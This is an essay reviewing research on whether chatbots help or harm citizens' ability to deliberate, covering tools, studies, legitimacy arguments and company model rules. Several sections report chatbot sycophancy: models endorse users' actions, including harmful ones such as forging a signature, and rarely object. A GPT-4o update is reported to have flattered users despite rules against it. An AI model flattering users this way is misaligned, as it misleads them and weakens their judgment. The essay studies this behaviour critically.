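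The conversations closest to a negotiation are those in which Zhu and colleagues had the chatbot look for common ground. But neither side had to reach an agreement, and failing to reach one had no consequences for the chatbot.

Some experiments did at least ask people to give up money. Walter let participants share $1 with someone who had started on the opposite side of the immigration question. The chatbot, the human persuaders and the text had all changed opinions, but none of them significantly affected how much participants gave. *Beyond argumentation*, however, reports that its questioning chatbot increased donations across party lines among people with extreme views. But donating is much easier than compromising, because the giver decides the amount alone.

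## Does talking with chatbots build or weaken the skills of deliberation?

A short session with a chatbot can help people write fairer proposals and may leave them more ready for an argument, but researchers have barely tested whether people argue better with each other afterwards. The evidence that chatbots weaken these skills is also indirect. Flattering advice makes people less inclined to admit fault in a personal quarrel, but this reflects a change in willingness more than in ability.

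### Practising compromise on recorded voices

An AI opponent is a poor partner for negotiating a compromise because it has no stake in the outcome. *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that partly gets around this problem by building its AI personas from the words of real people. An AI interviewer first talked with 90 US residents, a mix of liberals, moderates and conservatives, about the minimum wage and whether companies should hire domestic applicants before foreign ones.

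The user then drafts a policy on one of these topics. GPT-4.1 uses each interview to predict, from 0 to 100, how much that person would support the draft, and the screen shows 90 avatars ordered by that score. Clicking on an avatar plays 60 to 90 seconds of the person's own voice, cut from the interview to explain the predicted stance. When the user revises the draft, the avatars move. For example, a user who adds state-specific rates to a minimum wage proposal might see several predicted opponents become supporters, and can listen to find out why.

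The researchers randomly assigned 44 university students to the full tool or a reduced version. The reduced version showed how predicted support changed with each draft, but its avatars were plain icons with no voices or stories. All the students spent 30 to 45 minutes on the task, and those whose proposals won the most predicted support earned a $50 bonus.

Afterwards, students who had used the full tool rated their understanding of other people's perspectives higher (5.60 against 4.72, *d* = 0.82). They also gave higher ratings on four other scales, including problem-solving, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

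The researchers didn't rely only on students' own ratings. They had Claude Opus 4.6 mark every draft with the formula

*Q* = *V* × (*S*/3 + *J*/2 + *P*) / 3.

*V* is 1 for a good-faith policy and 0 for anything else. *S* measures how specific the draft is (0 to 3), *J* measures how well it is justified (0 to 2), and *P* is 1 if it acknowledges an opposing perspective and 0 otherwise. "Raise the minimum wage to $20" has one figure and no reason, so it scores about 0.22. Adding "although some small shops will struggle" raises the score to 0.56.

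Drafts written with the full tool averaged 0.46 and those written with the reduced version averaged 0.35, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Nearly four fifths of that gap comes from *P*, as students with the full tool acknowledged another perspective in 59% of their drafts on average, compared with 31% for students with the reduced version. The two groups hardly differed in how specific their drafts were or how well they justified them.

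The students with the full tool wrote better proposals, but they may not have become better at deliberating. They had just listened to people's objections, while the other students could mention only objections they thought of themselves. The trial ended with the session, so nobody wrote a proposal without Agora or negotiated one with a person who disagreed. A better test would give both groups a new topic and have them work without the tool.

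Agora's scoring may also teach students to be vague. Both groups reached 70–75% predicted support by the end, so acknowledging opponents did not improve students' leaderboard scores. In interviews, one student with the reduced version admitted to "trying to convolute the statement", and one with the full tool concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". Vague wording wins votes in real politics, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

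The predictions are also uncertain. They matched the interviewees' actual votes 82% of the time, but the researchers checked this only on the two original proposals, while students learn from the revised drafts. One student added a subsidy for small businesses to a draft and saw almost no change in predicted support. That could mean that the interviewees wouldn't have cared about the subsidy, or that the model failed to predict their reaction.

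### Discussion partners and coaches

Miller, Kelley and Staritz report in *PS: Political Science & Politics* that undergraduates may get some of the same benefits from discussing politics with an AI as from discussing it with each other. They list more openness to sharing views, the discovery of common ground and a small improvement in respect for other political views.

All three are worth having, but they describe how students feel about a discussion and what they find in it. They don't measure how well students argue or show what happens when students later argue with a person. A finding of similarity also means little unless the sample is large.

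Researchers at Brigham Young University treat productive disagreement as a skill people can train. In their project, *Artificial Intelligence and Improving Democratic Skills*, an AI coach first teaches people how to handle a divisive conversation and corrects them as they go. A separate AI agent then plays the difficult partner, so people can practice without risking their friendships and the researchers can see whether the coaching worked.

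Separating the coach from the examiner is sensible, because someone who does well when tested by their own coach might only have learned to please it. But the examiner is still a chatbot, so the test can only partly show whether the training transfers to conversations with other people, which is what the researchers want to find out. The project summary gives no figures to support its claim that guided practice can build confidence and reduce conflict. BYU's Social Science and AI Lab lists the study among its works in progress, and in 2026 the team had a paper on it, "Productive Disagreement as a Skill", on the programme of a political science conference.

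An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, reported in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), paired real people to discuss politics online while an AI suggested better ways to phrase their messages. The suggestions improved the quality and tone of the conversations without changing anyone's policy views. However, people had this help during the conversation and may go back to their old habits without it.

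In Hruschka and Appel's experiment, people picked up an accommodating manner from a chatbot but didn't show it in their later replies to another participant. This suggests that habits learned from a chatbot may not carry over to conversations with people.

People may need feedback to learn deliberation skills from chatbots. In *Can AI Teach Dialogue Skills to College Students?*, Carlson (2026) reviews the evidence on behalf of the Constructive Dialogue Institute, a non-profit that makes teaching materials on dialogue. In one study of negotiation training, people who bargained with an AI improved only if they received targeted feedback between rounds. In another, coaching with structured feedback helped people handle challenging conversations and control their emotions. Carlson recommends that colleges start with AI coaches and avoid AI conversation partners for now, because nobody has shown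 that arguing with one builds skills that carry over to other settings.

The case for coaches is weaker than that ranking makes it sound. Much of the evidence comes from studies of other skills, such as speaking a second language or supporting people with mental health problems. Carlson acknowledges that most studies measure improvement right away and within the exercise, and that much less is known about real conversations. A coach can also do harm. If it offers hints before students have struggled, they may come to depend on them, and if it rewards only one style of politeness, it may mark down students who express respect differently.

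Organisations are building practice tools anyway. *Squat Rack*, from the MIT Center for Constructive Communication, lets users practise difficult conversations aloud with a voice AI. Its designers argue that ordinary training courses leave people with the vocabulary of healthy disagreement but little practised skill. Braver Angels, an American group that brings Democrats and Republicans together, is testing AI sparring partners in its *Depolarization Dōjō*, where people can make mistakes before they try the same conversation with a person. Both projects rest on the assumption that skills practised with an AI carry over to conversations with people, which still needs testing.

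### How often do chatbots take the user's side in a quarrel?

Talking with an undemanding partner might weaken the skills of deliberation, if talking with a demanding one can build them. The best evidence is Cheng and colleagues' study of personal quarrels, published in *Science* in March 2026.

Its most quoted result is that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% is a difference in percentage points, which is easy to misread as a relative increase. In the preprint's counts for about 3,000 requests for personal advice, humans endorsed the user's action in 39% of replies that took a clear position. The models did so in 77% to 94%, or 87% on average. That is a gap of about 48 points, and it means the models endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as humans did.

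Those percentages leave out replies that took no clear position, which were the majority for humans and for every model. We can add them back using the preprint's counts.

| Who replied | Endorsed the action | Objected to it | Took no clear position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| Claude | 18% | 5% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% |
| Gemini | 28% | 7% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% |

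Seen this way, some of the models didn't endorse what users had done much more often than humans did, but they rarely objected. Humans objected in about a fifth of their replies, and none of the 11 models did so in more than about 7%. The human replies were mostly top-voted comments from Reddit, which may be blunter than the advice people get from friends. Still, anyone who relies on a chatbot for advice will hear few objections, and so get little practice at answering them.

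Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had clearly judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature (again counting only replies that took a clear position).

### What happens to the person who gets that advice?

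Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined a quarrel in which most people would think they were wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. The endorsing version sided with people about as often as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did when the researchers gave those models the same conversations.

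After the live chats, people who had talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise, take the first step or change their own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, which was the closest the researchers came to observing behaviour. In these messages, three quarters of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received endorsement.

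Participants also trusted the endorsing chatbot 6 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. The effects on judgment were about the same whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. These effects were stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective.

An analysis of the replies suggests why. The endorsing chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view significantly less often. For example, someone who described an argument with their sister would hear a lot about their own reasons and little about hers. These users got little help with stating an opponent's case fairly when they might have needed it.

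One important weakness of the experiments is that no group talked to a neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues left it out because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The results therefore show the difference between the effects of an approving chatbot and a disapproving one, and some of that difference may come from the disapproving chatbot persuading people to apologise.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who used the neutral one, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. These outcomes aren't the same as willingness to apologise, so the two studies can both be right. But together they suggest that flattery does less damage than the gap between endorsement and criticism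 implies, and that some of that gap comes from missing out on criticism.

### From a quarrel with a friend to a quarrel about guns

The conflicts in the live chats were small and personal. In one of the examples that participants used to jog their memories, someone had gone to an ex's art show without telling their partner. The researchers chose situations in which reasonable people could side with either party, so that opinions could change.

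In politics, as in a quarrel with a partner, people have to consider that they might be wrong and work out why a decent person sees things differently. If a chatbot leaves out the partner's side of the story, or a gun owner's case against licences, the user may mistake its one-sided answer for an objective one.

Other parts don't carry over to politics. Apologising makes sense after hurting a friend, but not for supporting gun licences. People also expect to see their friends again, which gives them a reason to make peace that they don't have with the other party's voters. Political views are usually older and firmer than opinions about a personal misunderstanding, so one conversation should shift them less. The experiments on political attitudes are consistent with this, since even chatbots instructed to flatter moved people's positions by only a few points or not at all.

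Cheng and colleagues' results are therefore decent evidence that one-sided support makes people less inclined to look for their own mistakes, but they provide little evidence of how large this effect is in politics. They also measure what people felt like doing right after a chat rather than their skills, and someone who doesn't feel like apologising may still know how to do it.

### Feeling surer and thinking less

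Moral dilemmas resemble political questions more closely, because they involve values and have no agreed answer. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 31 people discuss three moral dilemmas with an AI. They borrowed a distinction from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who thought that people in conversation protect each other's "face" both by showing approval and by not imposing.

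A chatbot can be sycophantic by agreeing with users too much or by challenging them too little. The researchers tested an actively sycophantic AI, which agreed with participants, and a passively sycophantic one, which only refrained from challenging them. They compared both with a neutral AI that did neither. Passive sycophancy counts because a user can come away unchallenged even if the chatbot never says "you're right".

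Sycophantic replies made people more confident in their decisions but reduced open-minded thinking. Participants felt supported, yet found the conversations unproductive. The neutral AI made them uncomfortable at first but led to more flexible thinking and what the researchers considered more meaningful deliberation. This fits Parker's description of productive anxiety in classroom debates.

With 31 participants, the study can suggest such an effect but can't establish how large or common it is. It also looked at how people thought about the dilemma at hand, so it doesn't show a lasting change in how they think. Someone who thinks lazily about one question with a flattering adviser may still think hard about the next one with a friend.

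A much larger study found no lasting change of this kind. Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal dilemmas with a chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks, as part of an experiment with 1,364 participants. At the end, those with the sycophantic chatbot scored about the same on intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one's beliefs may be wrong, as those with the neutral one (*d* = 0.01). The chatbot's instructions or the kind of dilemma might explain why Ryu and colleagues found a different result. It is also quite possible that flattery affects how people think about a question while they discuss it but doesn't change their intellectual humility in general, at least over three weeks.

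### The deskilling argument

Deskilling means losing an ability, or never gaining it, because a machine does the task instead. The argument that chatbots could deskill citizens starts from the premise that people learn to argue by practising, and that practice works only if they find reasons and answer objections themselves. A chatbot can write the reasons for them, and an agreeable one raises no objections. On this argument, users come away feeling more capable, so they see no need to practise with anyone else.

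Research on debate and discussion in schools supports the first part fairly well. The best evidence that a chatbot can spoil practice comes from mathematics. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), which Carlson discusses, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had high school students practise with ordinary GPT-4, with a version designed as a tutor, or without AI. Students who had used ordinary GPT-4 did worse in a later exam without AI than students who had practised without it. Those who had used the tutor, which had safeguards such as giving hints instead of answers, did not do worse.

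Wider research on schools shows a similar pattern, with many exceptions. For *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from Stanford University's AI Hub for Education, Walker, Fesler and colleagues drew 52 studies that could test cause and effect from a collection of 1,686 papers. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

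Many of the gains also depend on having access to the AI. In the March edition, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found that students tended to do better while they could use AI, with mixed results once they couldn't. *AI is in nearly every classroom* cites the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which similarly found that the gains often disappear and sometimes reverse when students lose access. This is a good reason to be careful with results like Agora's, where students wrote better proposals while using the tool.

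These findings apply only loosely to politics, however. Only five of the newly added studies of students took place in American schools, and the reviewers warn against generalising even to other schools. The March edition also found little research on social and emotional development, the area closest to listening and staying civil. Summaries that make AI in education look like a clear success are especially suspect. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 papers that each pooled the results of earlier studies. All 39 had found a benefit, but the audit found serious flaws in this research that peer review had missed.

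Some evidence supports the last step, the false sense of mastery. Flattered users feel more certain of their decisions and more convinced that they are in the right. Carlson worries that praise from an AI coach could have the same effect, so that students enter real arguments more confident but no better prepared. No study has compared how skilled people feel after practicing political argument with a chatbot to how well they then argue against a person.

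People might also lose practice by talking to other people less, but the evidence for this is mixed. In one of the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot and then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those with the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to feel they had already talked it through enough (*d* = 0.26). They also expected it to take more effort to make the other person understand (*d* = 0.18). But in the three-week study, people with the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as those with the neutral one, and were only slightly less satisfied with it (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

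The argument also depends on people already having practice that they could lose. Some of the Americans in Mutz's surveys discussed politics with nobody. For someone who never argues with opponents, a chatbot that raises even a few objections would add practice. The people with the most to lose are probably those who now test their opinions on a sceptical friend and might stop, and students who are still learning to make a case.

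### Nobody has watched for months

As of December 2026, no study appears to have tracked people's civic deliberation skills over months of ordinary chatbot use. The longest experiment on sycophancy lasted three weeks and dealt with personal advice. Ibrahim and colleagues describe it as the first longitudinal experimental evidence on the subject, and say the effects of months or years of use remain an open question. Velez and colleagues studied people on a chatbot platform for about three months, but measured political attitudes rather than deliberation skills.

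A platform like theirs could be used to run the missing study. Researchers would record each participant discussing an issue with a stranger who disagrees, then randomly assign them an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot for everyday use. Six months later, each participant would repeat the discussion with a different stranger. Raters who didn't know which chatbot each person had used would score how well participants listened, gave reasons and stated the other side's case. A group with no chatbot would also be useful, although keeping people away from chatbots for six months would be hard.

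Such a study should also look at conversations that aren't about politics. Most people seldom discuss politics with chatbots, so political flattery has little opportunity to weaken their skills. If chatbots do change how citizens argue, much of the change may come from habits people form through other uses, such as asking who was right in a family row or having a chatbot write a difficult email.

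## Can a conversation with a machine count as democratic deliberation?

A conversation with a machine can prepare people for democratic deliberation, but it can't replace citizens giving reasons to one another. If a law's supporters must give its opponents reasons for it, talking with a chatbot can't meet that requirement. But in an October 2026 experiment, seven minutes with a chatbot that asked questions improved the discussions people then had with each other.

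Critics of machine deliberation often fail to separate three claims: that talking to a machine cannot make a decision legitimate, that it cannot improve anyone's judgment, and that it cannot give people the habits that self-government needs. The claim about legitimacy is mostly conceptual, since it depends on what makes a decision legitimate, and no experiment could refute it. The claim about judgment is empirical, and there is already some evidence that talking to a machine can improve it. The claim about habits is also largely empirical, but nobody has run the long-term studies that would settle it.

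### The argument from legitimacy

We can set out the case against machine deliberation as three premises and a conclusion.

1. A law that binds people who voted against it is legitimate only if its supporters have offered them reasons and listened to theirs.
2. Only people who have to live under the law, and who answer to each other for what they say, can owe one another such reasons.
3. A chatbot doesn't live under the law and answers to nobody.
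4. So exchanging reasons with a chatbot does nothing to make the law legitimate.

The first premise is a rough version of a view held by Habermas and by Gutmann and Thompson. *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human* (Pressly, 2026) gives the fullest defence of the other two, but it is a workshop draft and its argument may change.

Pressly sets aside the faults of current chatbots and imagines an ideal one called Citibot, which is publicly owned, free to everyone and at least as good at deliberating as people. Pressly accepts that Citibot could exchange reasons about politics. But a king and his tax adviser could do the same, and their exchange wouldn't be democratic, because democratic deliberation requires partners of equal standing.

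According to Pressly, Citibot can't be a partner in democratic deliberation. It can't dismiss its users, who can close the app whenever they like. Its owners can modify or delete it, but the state can't punish it. Citizens should take each other's reasons seriously partly because they could have been born into each other's circumstances, and this doesn't apply to Citibot because nobody could have been born a computer program.

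*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reviews projects that used language models to summarise public comments, combine many opinions into one statement, stand in for voters or facilitate discussions. Lazar and Manuali's main concern is the losing side. People who lose a majority vote have a reason to accept the result because they can see how the votes were counted. If a language model works out what the group wants, the losers can't inspect or reproduce its reasoning, or rule out that somebody manipulated it.

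Lazar and Manuali therefore want to keep language models well away from formal decisions. A more transparent model would partly meet their objection, although they doubt that neural networks will ever be transparent enough. Pressly's objection is different: the chatbot has no stake. Greater transparency would not change that, and Pressly's Citibot has no technical faults to fix.

Lazar and Manuali's argument is also no objection to talking to a chatbot before voting, because the losing side can still check the vote count. In fact, they want language models to help in what they call the informal public sphere, where people look for information and argue outside official procedures. Models could moderate online content or help people who struggle with the national language.

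### What the losing side can complain about

Suppose the 100 voters in a town are deciding whether to require gun licences. Each spends an evening with a chatbot that argues expertly against their view, and they then vote 55 to 45 for licences. The vote was fair, but the 45 can still complain that none of the 55 listened to them or gave them a reason. If the first premise is right, this complaint is justified, however good the chatbot was.

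The 45 could make the same complaint if everyone had spent the evening reading a book. Books don't make laws legitimate either, but nobody thinks people should stop reading before they vote. In a country of millions, most winners never speak to most losers, and people exchange reasons through newspapers, campaigns, parliaments and family arguments. Conversations with chatbots would weaken a law's legitimacy if they replaced that exchange, but they needn't while it continues.

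The first premise can also be disputed. If a fair vote is enough to make a law legitimate, people don't need to talk to their neighbours first, and talking to a chatbot instead doesn't make the law less legitimate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* challenges the emphasis on deliberation in research on AI and democracy, and proposes studying lasting democratic publics and how they shape collective behaviour. Someone who takes this view could accept every step of the argument and still think it misses what matters.

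The second premise shows only that a chatbot can't be a party to the decision, because it has no stake in it. A chatbot can still offer reasons. A Canadian criminologist who explains the evidence on gun licences to American voters won't have to live under their law, but that doesn't make her evidence any worse. She just can't accept the law on behalf of gun owners or give up their right to object to it.

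The third premise is weaker when a chatbot speaks for a particular person. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) study "AI-delegated deliberation", in which AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users, and have deployed a system called Habermolt to observe it. An agent that speaks for a gun owner represents the owner's stake, much as a lawyer represents a client's. The point about stakes is therefore not enough to reject such agents.

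Lazar and Manuali offer two better objections. The first is that systems that predict a person's views from earlier answers treat those views as fixed, though designers could partly solve this by consulting the person again during the process. The second, which is harder to solve, is that the gun owner never meets the people who disagree, so neither side can change the other's mind. Lazar and Manuali consider engaging with people who disagree valuable in itself, even if the agent would have reached the same agreement.

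People also seem wary of delegation. In a global survey of 1,040 people by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), respondents wanted AI that improves their own ability to take part in civic life, and were generally unsure about AI that makes decisions for them.

Experiments could test one part of the dispute about legitimacy. Lazar and Manuali think that a transparent procedure helps losers accept defeat, which is partly a prediction about how people behave. Researchers could have groups reach the same decision either by a vote or through a model's verdict, then ask the losers whether they accept it. Their answers wouldn't establish whether the procedure was legitimate, because people might accept an unfair procedure for its convenience or reject a fair one because they dislike AI.

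### Thinking before talking

The best case for giving chatbots a limited role is that they could help people prepare for arguments, which people already do alone by reading or by imagining an opponent, as Mill recommended when no real one was available. The political theorist Robert Goodin calls this "deliberation within". If it is a legitimate part of democratic life, and a chatbot can help people do it better, then using one should be acceptable too, as long as people go on to talk to each other.

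Private reflection may matter more than it seems. Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied citizens' juries, in which small groups of citizens consider a public issue, and found that attitudes changed more while people gathered information and reflected than during the formal discussion. However, people who reflect alone tend to collect reasons for their own side, as Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts. So the argument depends on whether people reflect better with a chatbot than they do alone.

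*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans. Participants read a neutral introduction to one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people on Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. They then spent seven minutes either watching an unrelated video, writing down their thoughts in response to fixed questions, or talking to a chatbot.

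The chatbot had instructions to stay neutral. It asked people what they thought, which parts they knew and which they were assuming, and how someone on the other side might reason. The fixed questions were on the same topics. Participants then discussed the policy by text in groups of three, without AI.

The researchers scored the discussions with an adapted version of the Discourse Quality Index, which measures qualities such as how well people justify their views, how respectfully they treat counterarguments and whether they look for agreement. Groups prepared by the chatbot scored higher than those who had watched the video (*d* = 0.31) or written alone (*d* = 0.27). Writing alone made no detectable difference to the discussions, but it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did (*d* = 0.14).

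The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed, where the chatbot's advantage over the video was somewhat larger (*d* = 0.38). In the 88 groups without opposing views, the three kinds of preparation led to similar discussions. The chatbot doesn't seem to have steered people, since opinions changed by about the same amount overall in all three conditions. But 30% of people who talked to the chatbot changed their answer before the discussion, compared with 23% after writing and 17% after the video. This fits Goodin's idea that people can do some of their deliberating in advance.

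The language model that rated the discussions, Gemma 4, had also run the reflective chats, so it may have given higher scores to people who picked up its way of talking. Checks against a second model and against human judgments of 108 messages make this less likely. The study measured only one discussion, held straight after the preparation, and a better discussion doesn't always lead to a better decision.

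Still, this is decent evidence that talking to a machine can improve judgment. It is also one of the few tests of how people argue with each other after using a chatbot. The researchers say the result may not extend to default chatbots, because companies build those to answer questions. A chatbot that reassured people that they were right might prepare them for argument less well than a blank page would.

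### Deliberation for millions

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, want to use AI to bring deliberation to far more people. Citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, and even well-funded deliberative polls reach only a few hundred people. Most other citizens get a comment form or a social media feed. At little extra cost per person, AI could prompt people to reflect, summarise thousands of contributions and moderate discussions, all without drawing conclusions for anyone.

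Their position is closer to Lazar and Manuali's than the title suggests. They cite the pair with approval and agree that language models should be kept well away from formal decisions. They also warn that people who let a language model form their opinions may become less able to reason independently and end up with less coherent preferences. They argue that a system that produced consensus without human deliberation would skip the learning that makes agreement valuable. They therefore want AI help to be optional, to offer several choices rather than one recommendation, and to leave some effort to the user.

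Researchers disagree about how much such help would achieve. Lazar and Manuali point out that people in experiments are like jurors, discussing questions that mostly don't affect them directly. Real politics involves unequal power and competing interests, and they suspect that people make concessions mainly when they meet face to face. Enríquez and colleagues reply that in-person meetings can't reach whole populations, and that well-designed online discussions can achieve comparable results. But they acknowledge that the evidence shows only that parts of AI-assisted deliberation can work in carefully designed settings.

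Lazar and Manuali also doubt that a shortage of facilitators is what holds deliberation back. They think voters' unwillingness to spend the time is a bigger obstacle. If so, AI could make the problem worse by discouraging people from taking part.

### Would people take part?

In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) found that the use of AI in running a deliberation makes some people less interested in taking part. In February 2025, they surveyed 1,850 people chosen to match the German population. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in running a deliberation, drawn at random from a list of 12 that included choosing topics, summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. Three of the six tasks were randomly assigned to AI and the other three to humans. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part.

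On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents' interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task, and they rated the quality of the deliberation 0.29 points lower. The researchers call this the "AI penalty". The drop in interest is fairly small, about 0.15 standard deviations, and people who expected large benefits from AI showed little or no penalty. But if people who distrust AI stay away, the participants will be less representative of the public.

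The survey covered AI as an organiser far more than as someone to argue with. Only one of the 12 tasks, in which AI played out other perspectives, resembled an AI opponent, and all the situations were hypothetical. People who have tried AI-run deliberation seem to like it better than people asked to imagine it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which participants rated discussions with an AI facilitator about as highly as those with a human one on several measures. But those participants had already agreed to take part, so their ratings don't show how many others the AI would have put off.

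Nobody appears to have repeated the German survey, so it isn't clear whether attitudes have changed since. The nearest comparison is a pair of experiments in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, by the same two researchers (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026). The experiments ran in February and March 2026, with 1,800 people each in the United States and Britain. Participants named an issue that mattered to them and read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to talk to them, through either a human campaigner or a chatbot.

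This time, AI made no significant difference to people's willingness to take part (0.02 points higher in the US and 0.03 lower in Britain). But people found contact through a chatbot less acceptable, by 0.58 points in the US and 0.55 in Britain on a seven-point scale, and thought worse of the organisation behind it. The results suggest that people can be willing to talk to a political chatbot while disapproving of its use. They don't show that reluctance has faded, because the countries and the activity differ from those in the German survey.

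In Britain, the more people avoided political conversations, the more willing they were to talk to the chatbot relative to the human. This fits the earlier finding by Lira Luttges and colleagues that some people will try very hard to avoid a human opponent but mind a chatbot less.

### Can machine talk form citizens?

Even people who use a chatbot only for practice may pick up bad habits, according to the second half of Pressly's draft. Just as smartphone owners find typing on an old phone's number keys slow, people used to a patient and well-informed chatbot may start to see a neighbour who rambles and gets facts wrong as an obstacle. They might lose patience with each other, get used to being rude to something that never walks away, or lose practice at judging arguments and working out what others mean.

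Pressly acknowledges that these dangers are unlikely to be catastrophic, but argues for caution because habits are hard to reverse. The evidence is mostly indirect. The draft cites a study in which students who wrote essays with a language model became less inclined to evaluate its output critically. Pressly assumes that political discussion works in a similar way, but writing an essay with help is quite different from answering a chatbot's questions. In the experiment by Li, Qian and colleagues, people reported a better understanding of their opponents' reasons after using the chatbot than after writing alone or watching the video. However, the experiment measured this after seven minutes, so it doesn't test the effects over years that worry Pressly.

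People who build or promote tools for deliberation share some of this concern. Roy, Lessig and Tang (2025) say in *Conversation Networks* that communities need "civic muscle", the skills and habits of taking part. They want AI to help with logistics and analysis without coming between people in a citizens' assembly. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* argues that too much automation could defeat part of an assembly's purpose, because assemblies also develop their members' civic capacities.

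The claim about citizens is partly conceptual. Pressly thinks that even a discussion that gets nowhere is worth having because it reminds people that they are stuck with each other. A chatbot can't give that reminder, since the user can always close it, but this doesn't mean that talking to one makes people worse at living with their neighbours. Lazar and Manuali's remark that nobody develops civic virtue by delegating politics to an AI agent doesn't show this either, because people who practise arguing with a chatbot still do the arguing themselves.

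The missing long-term study of deliberation skills could also test Pressly's prediction if it ended with a conversation with a difficult human partner, someone who repeats himself, misunderstands and sometimes gets annoyed. Researchers would record how long participants kept listening and whether they agreed to meet him again. If Pressly is right, people who had practised with a chatbot should give up sooner than those who hadn't, even if they had become better at making their case.

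## How can chatbots be built to support disagreement among citizens?

The designs with the best evidence put AI between people who disagree, to reword a message, draft a joint statement or raise an argument that nobody has mentioned. There are few results so far on tools that help voters think through an issue alone. Company rules for general chatbots such as ChatGPT affect far more people, but the chatbots don't always follow them.

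An example can show how the designs differ. Suppose someone writes, "Immigrants push down wages, so we should let fewer of them in." Researchers can test the claim about wages. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found that immigration has very little effect on average wages over ten years or more, and that any losses fall mainly on earlier immigrants and on workers who didn't finish high school. Whether to admit fewer people also depends on values, such as how to weigh those workers' pay against the gains to employers and new immigrants.

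### Rules for general chatbots

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models, forbids ChatGPT from steering users toward an agenda of its own. OpenAI's definition of steering includes selective emphasis, leaving out viewpoints, and refusing to discuss controversial subjects. On moral questions such as euthanasia, ChatGPT should give the strongest arguments for each position without taking a stance. It should answer plainly when there is no real dispute, such as over whether slavery is wrong.

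Users can still ask a chatbot to argue one side. If someone writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", OpenAI expects ChatGPT to make the case for taxes and treats a polite refusal to argue as a violation.

Anthropic takes a similar approach in Claude's constitution, published in January 2026. It wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and it counts selective emphasis that creates a false impression as deception. On politics, Claude should offer balanced information in neutral terms, make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and keep any opinion on issues such as abortion to itself. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, and Claude generates some of the training data from it.

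Both companies say they want to protect users' own reasoning. One of Anthropic's reasons is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all toward one view could affect society more than an individual doing the same. The company accepts people relying on Claude if they would endorse that on reflection, but makes an exception for people who want to improve their own abilities. By that standard, if a student wants to get better at arguing about immigration, Claude should offer questions and objections instead of a finished speech.

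Under either company's rules, a good reply to the opinion about immigration would start with the evidence on wages, including the possible losses for workers who didn't finish high school. It would then give the best case for admitting fewer people and the best case against, and let the user decide. It could be friendly, but it shouldn't call the wage claim a great point.

Businesses that build products on these models can change the defaults, however. OpenAI lets them instruct its models to argue for one side, and acknowledges that users may not know. Anthropic also lets businesses change Claude's political defaults, within limits. A user who expresses the same opinion in a campaign group's app could therefore get a very different reply.

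Writing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In the February 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI had already told the assistant not to say yes to everything "like a sycophant" (quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy*, 2026). Two months later, it released the GPT-4o update that flattered users. *SpecEval* (2025) cites that update as an example of the gap between developers' promises and their models' behaviour. OpenAI describes the rules as partly a target to train and test models against, and it keeps revising them. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), in August 2026 it clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for opinions that rest on a factual claim.

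### What the companies test

*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* describes OpenAI's test for political bias, which checks whether ChatGPT presents political opinions as its own, amplifies a user's emotional political language or covers a contested topic from one side. The article points out that OpenAI never defines bias, but checking for amplified emotion and one-sided coverage should still catch much of the sycophancy that matters in politics.

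Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, uses pairs of requests from opposite sides of an issue. For example, one request might ask the chatbot to argue for admitting more immigrants and the other to argue for admitting fewer. A language model then judges whether the two replies are equally thorough and helpful.
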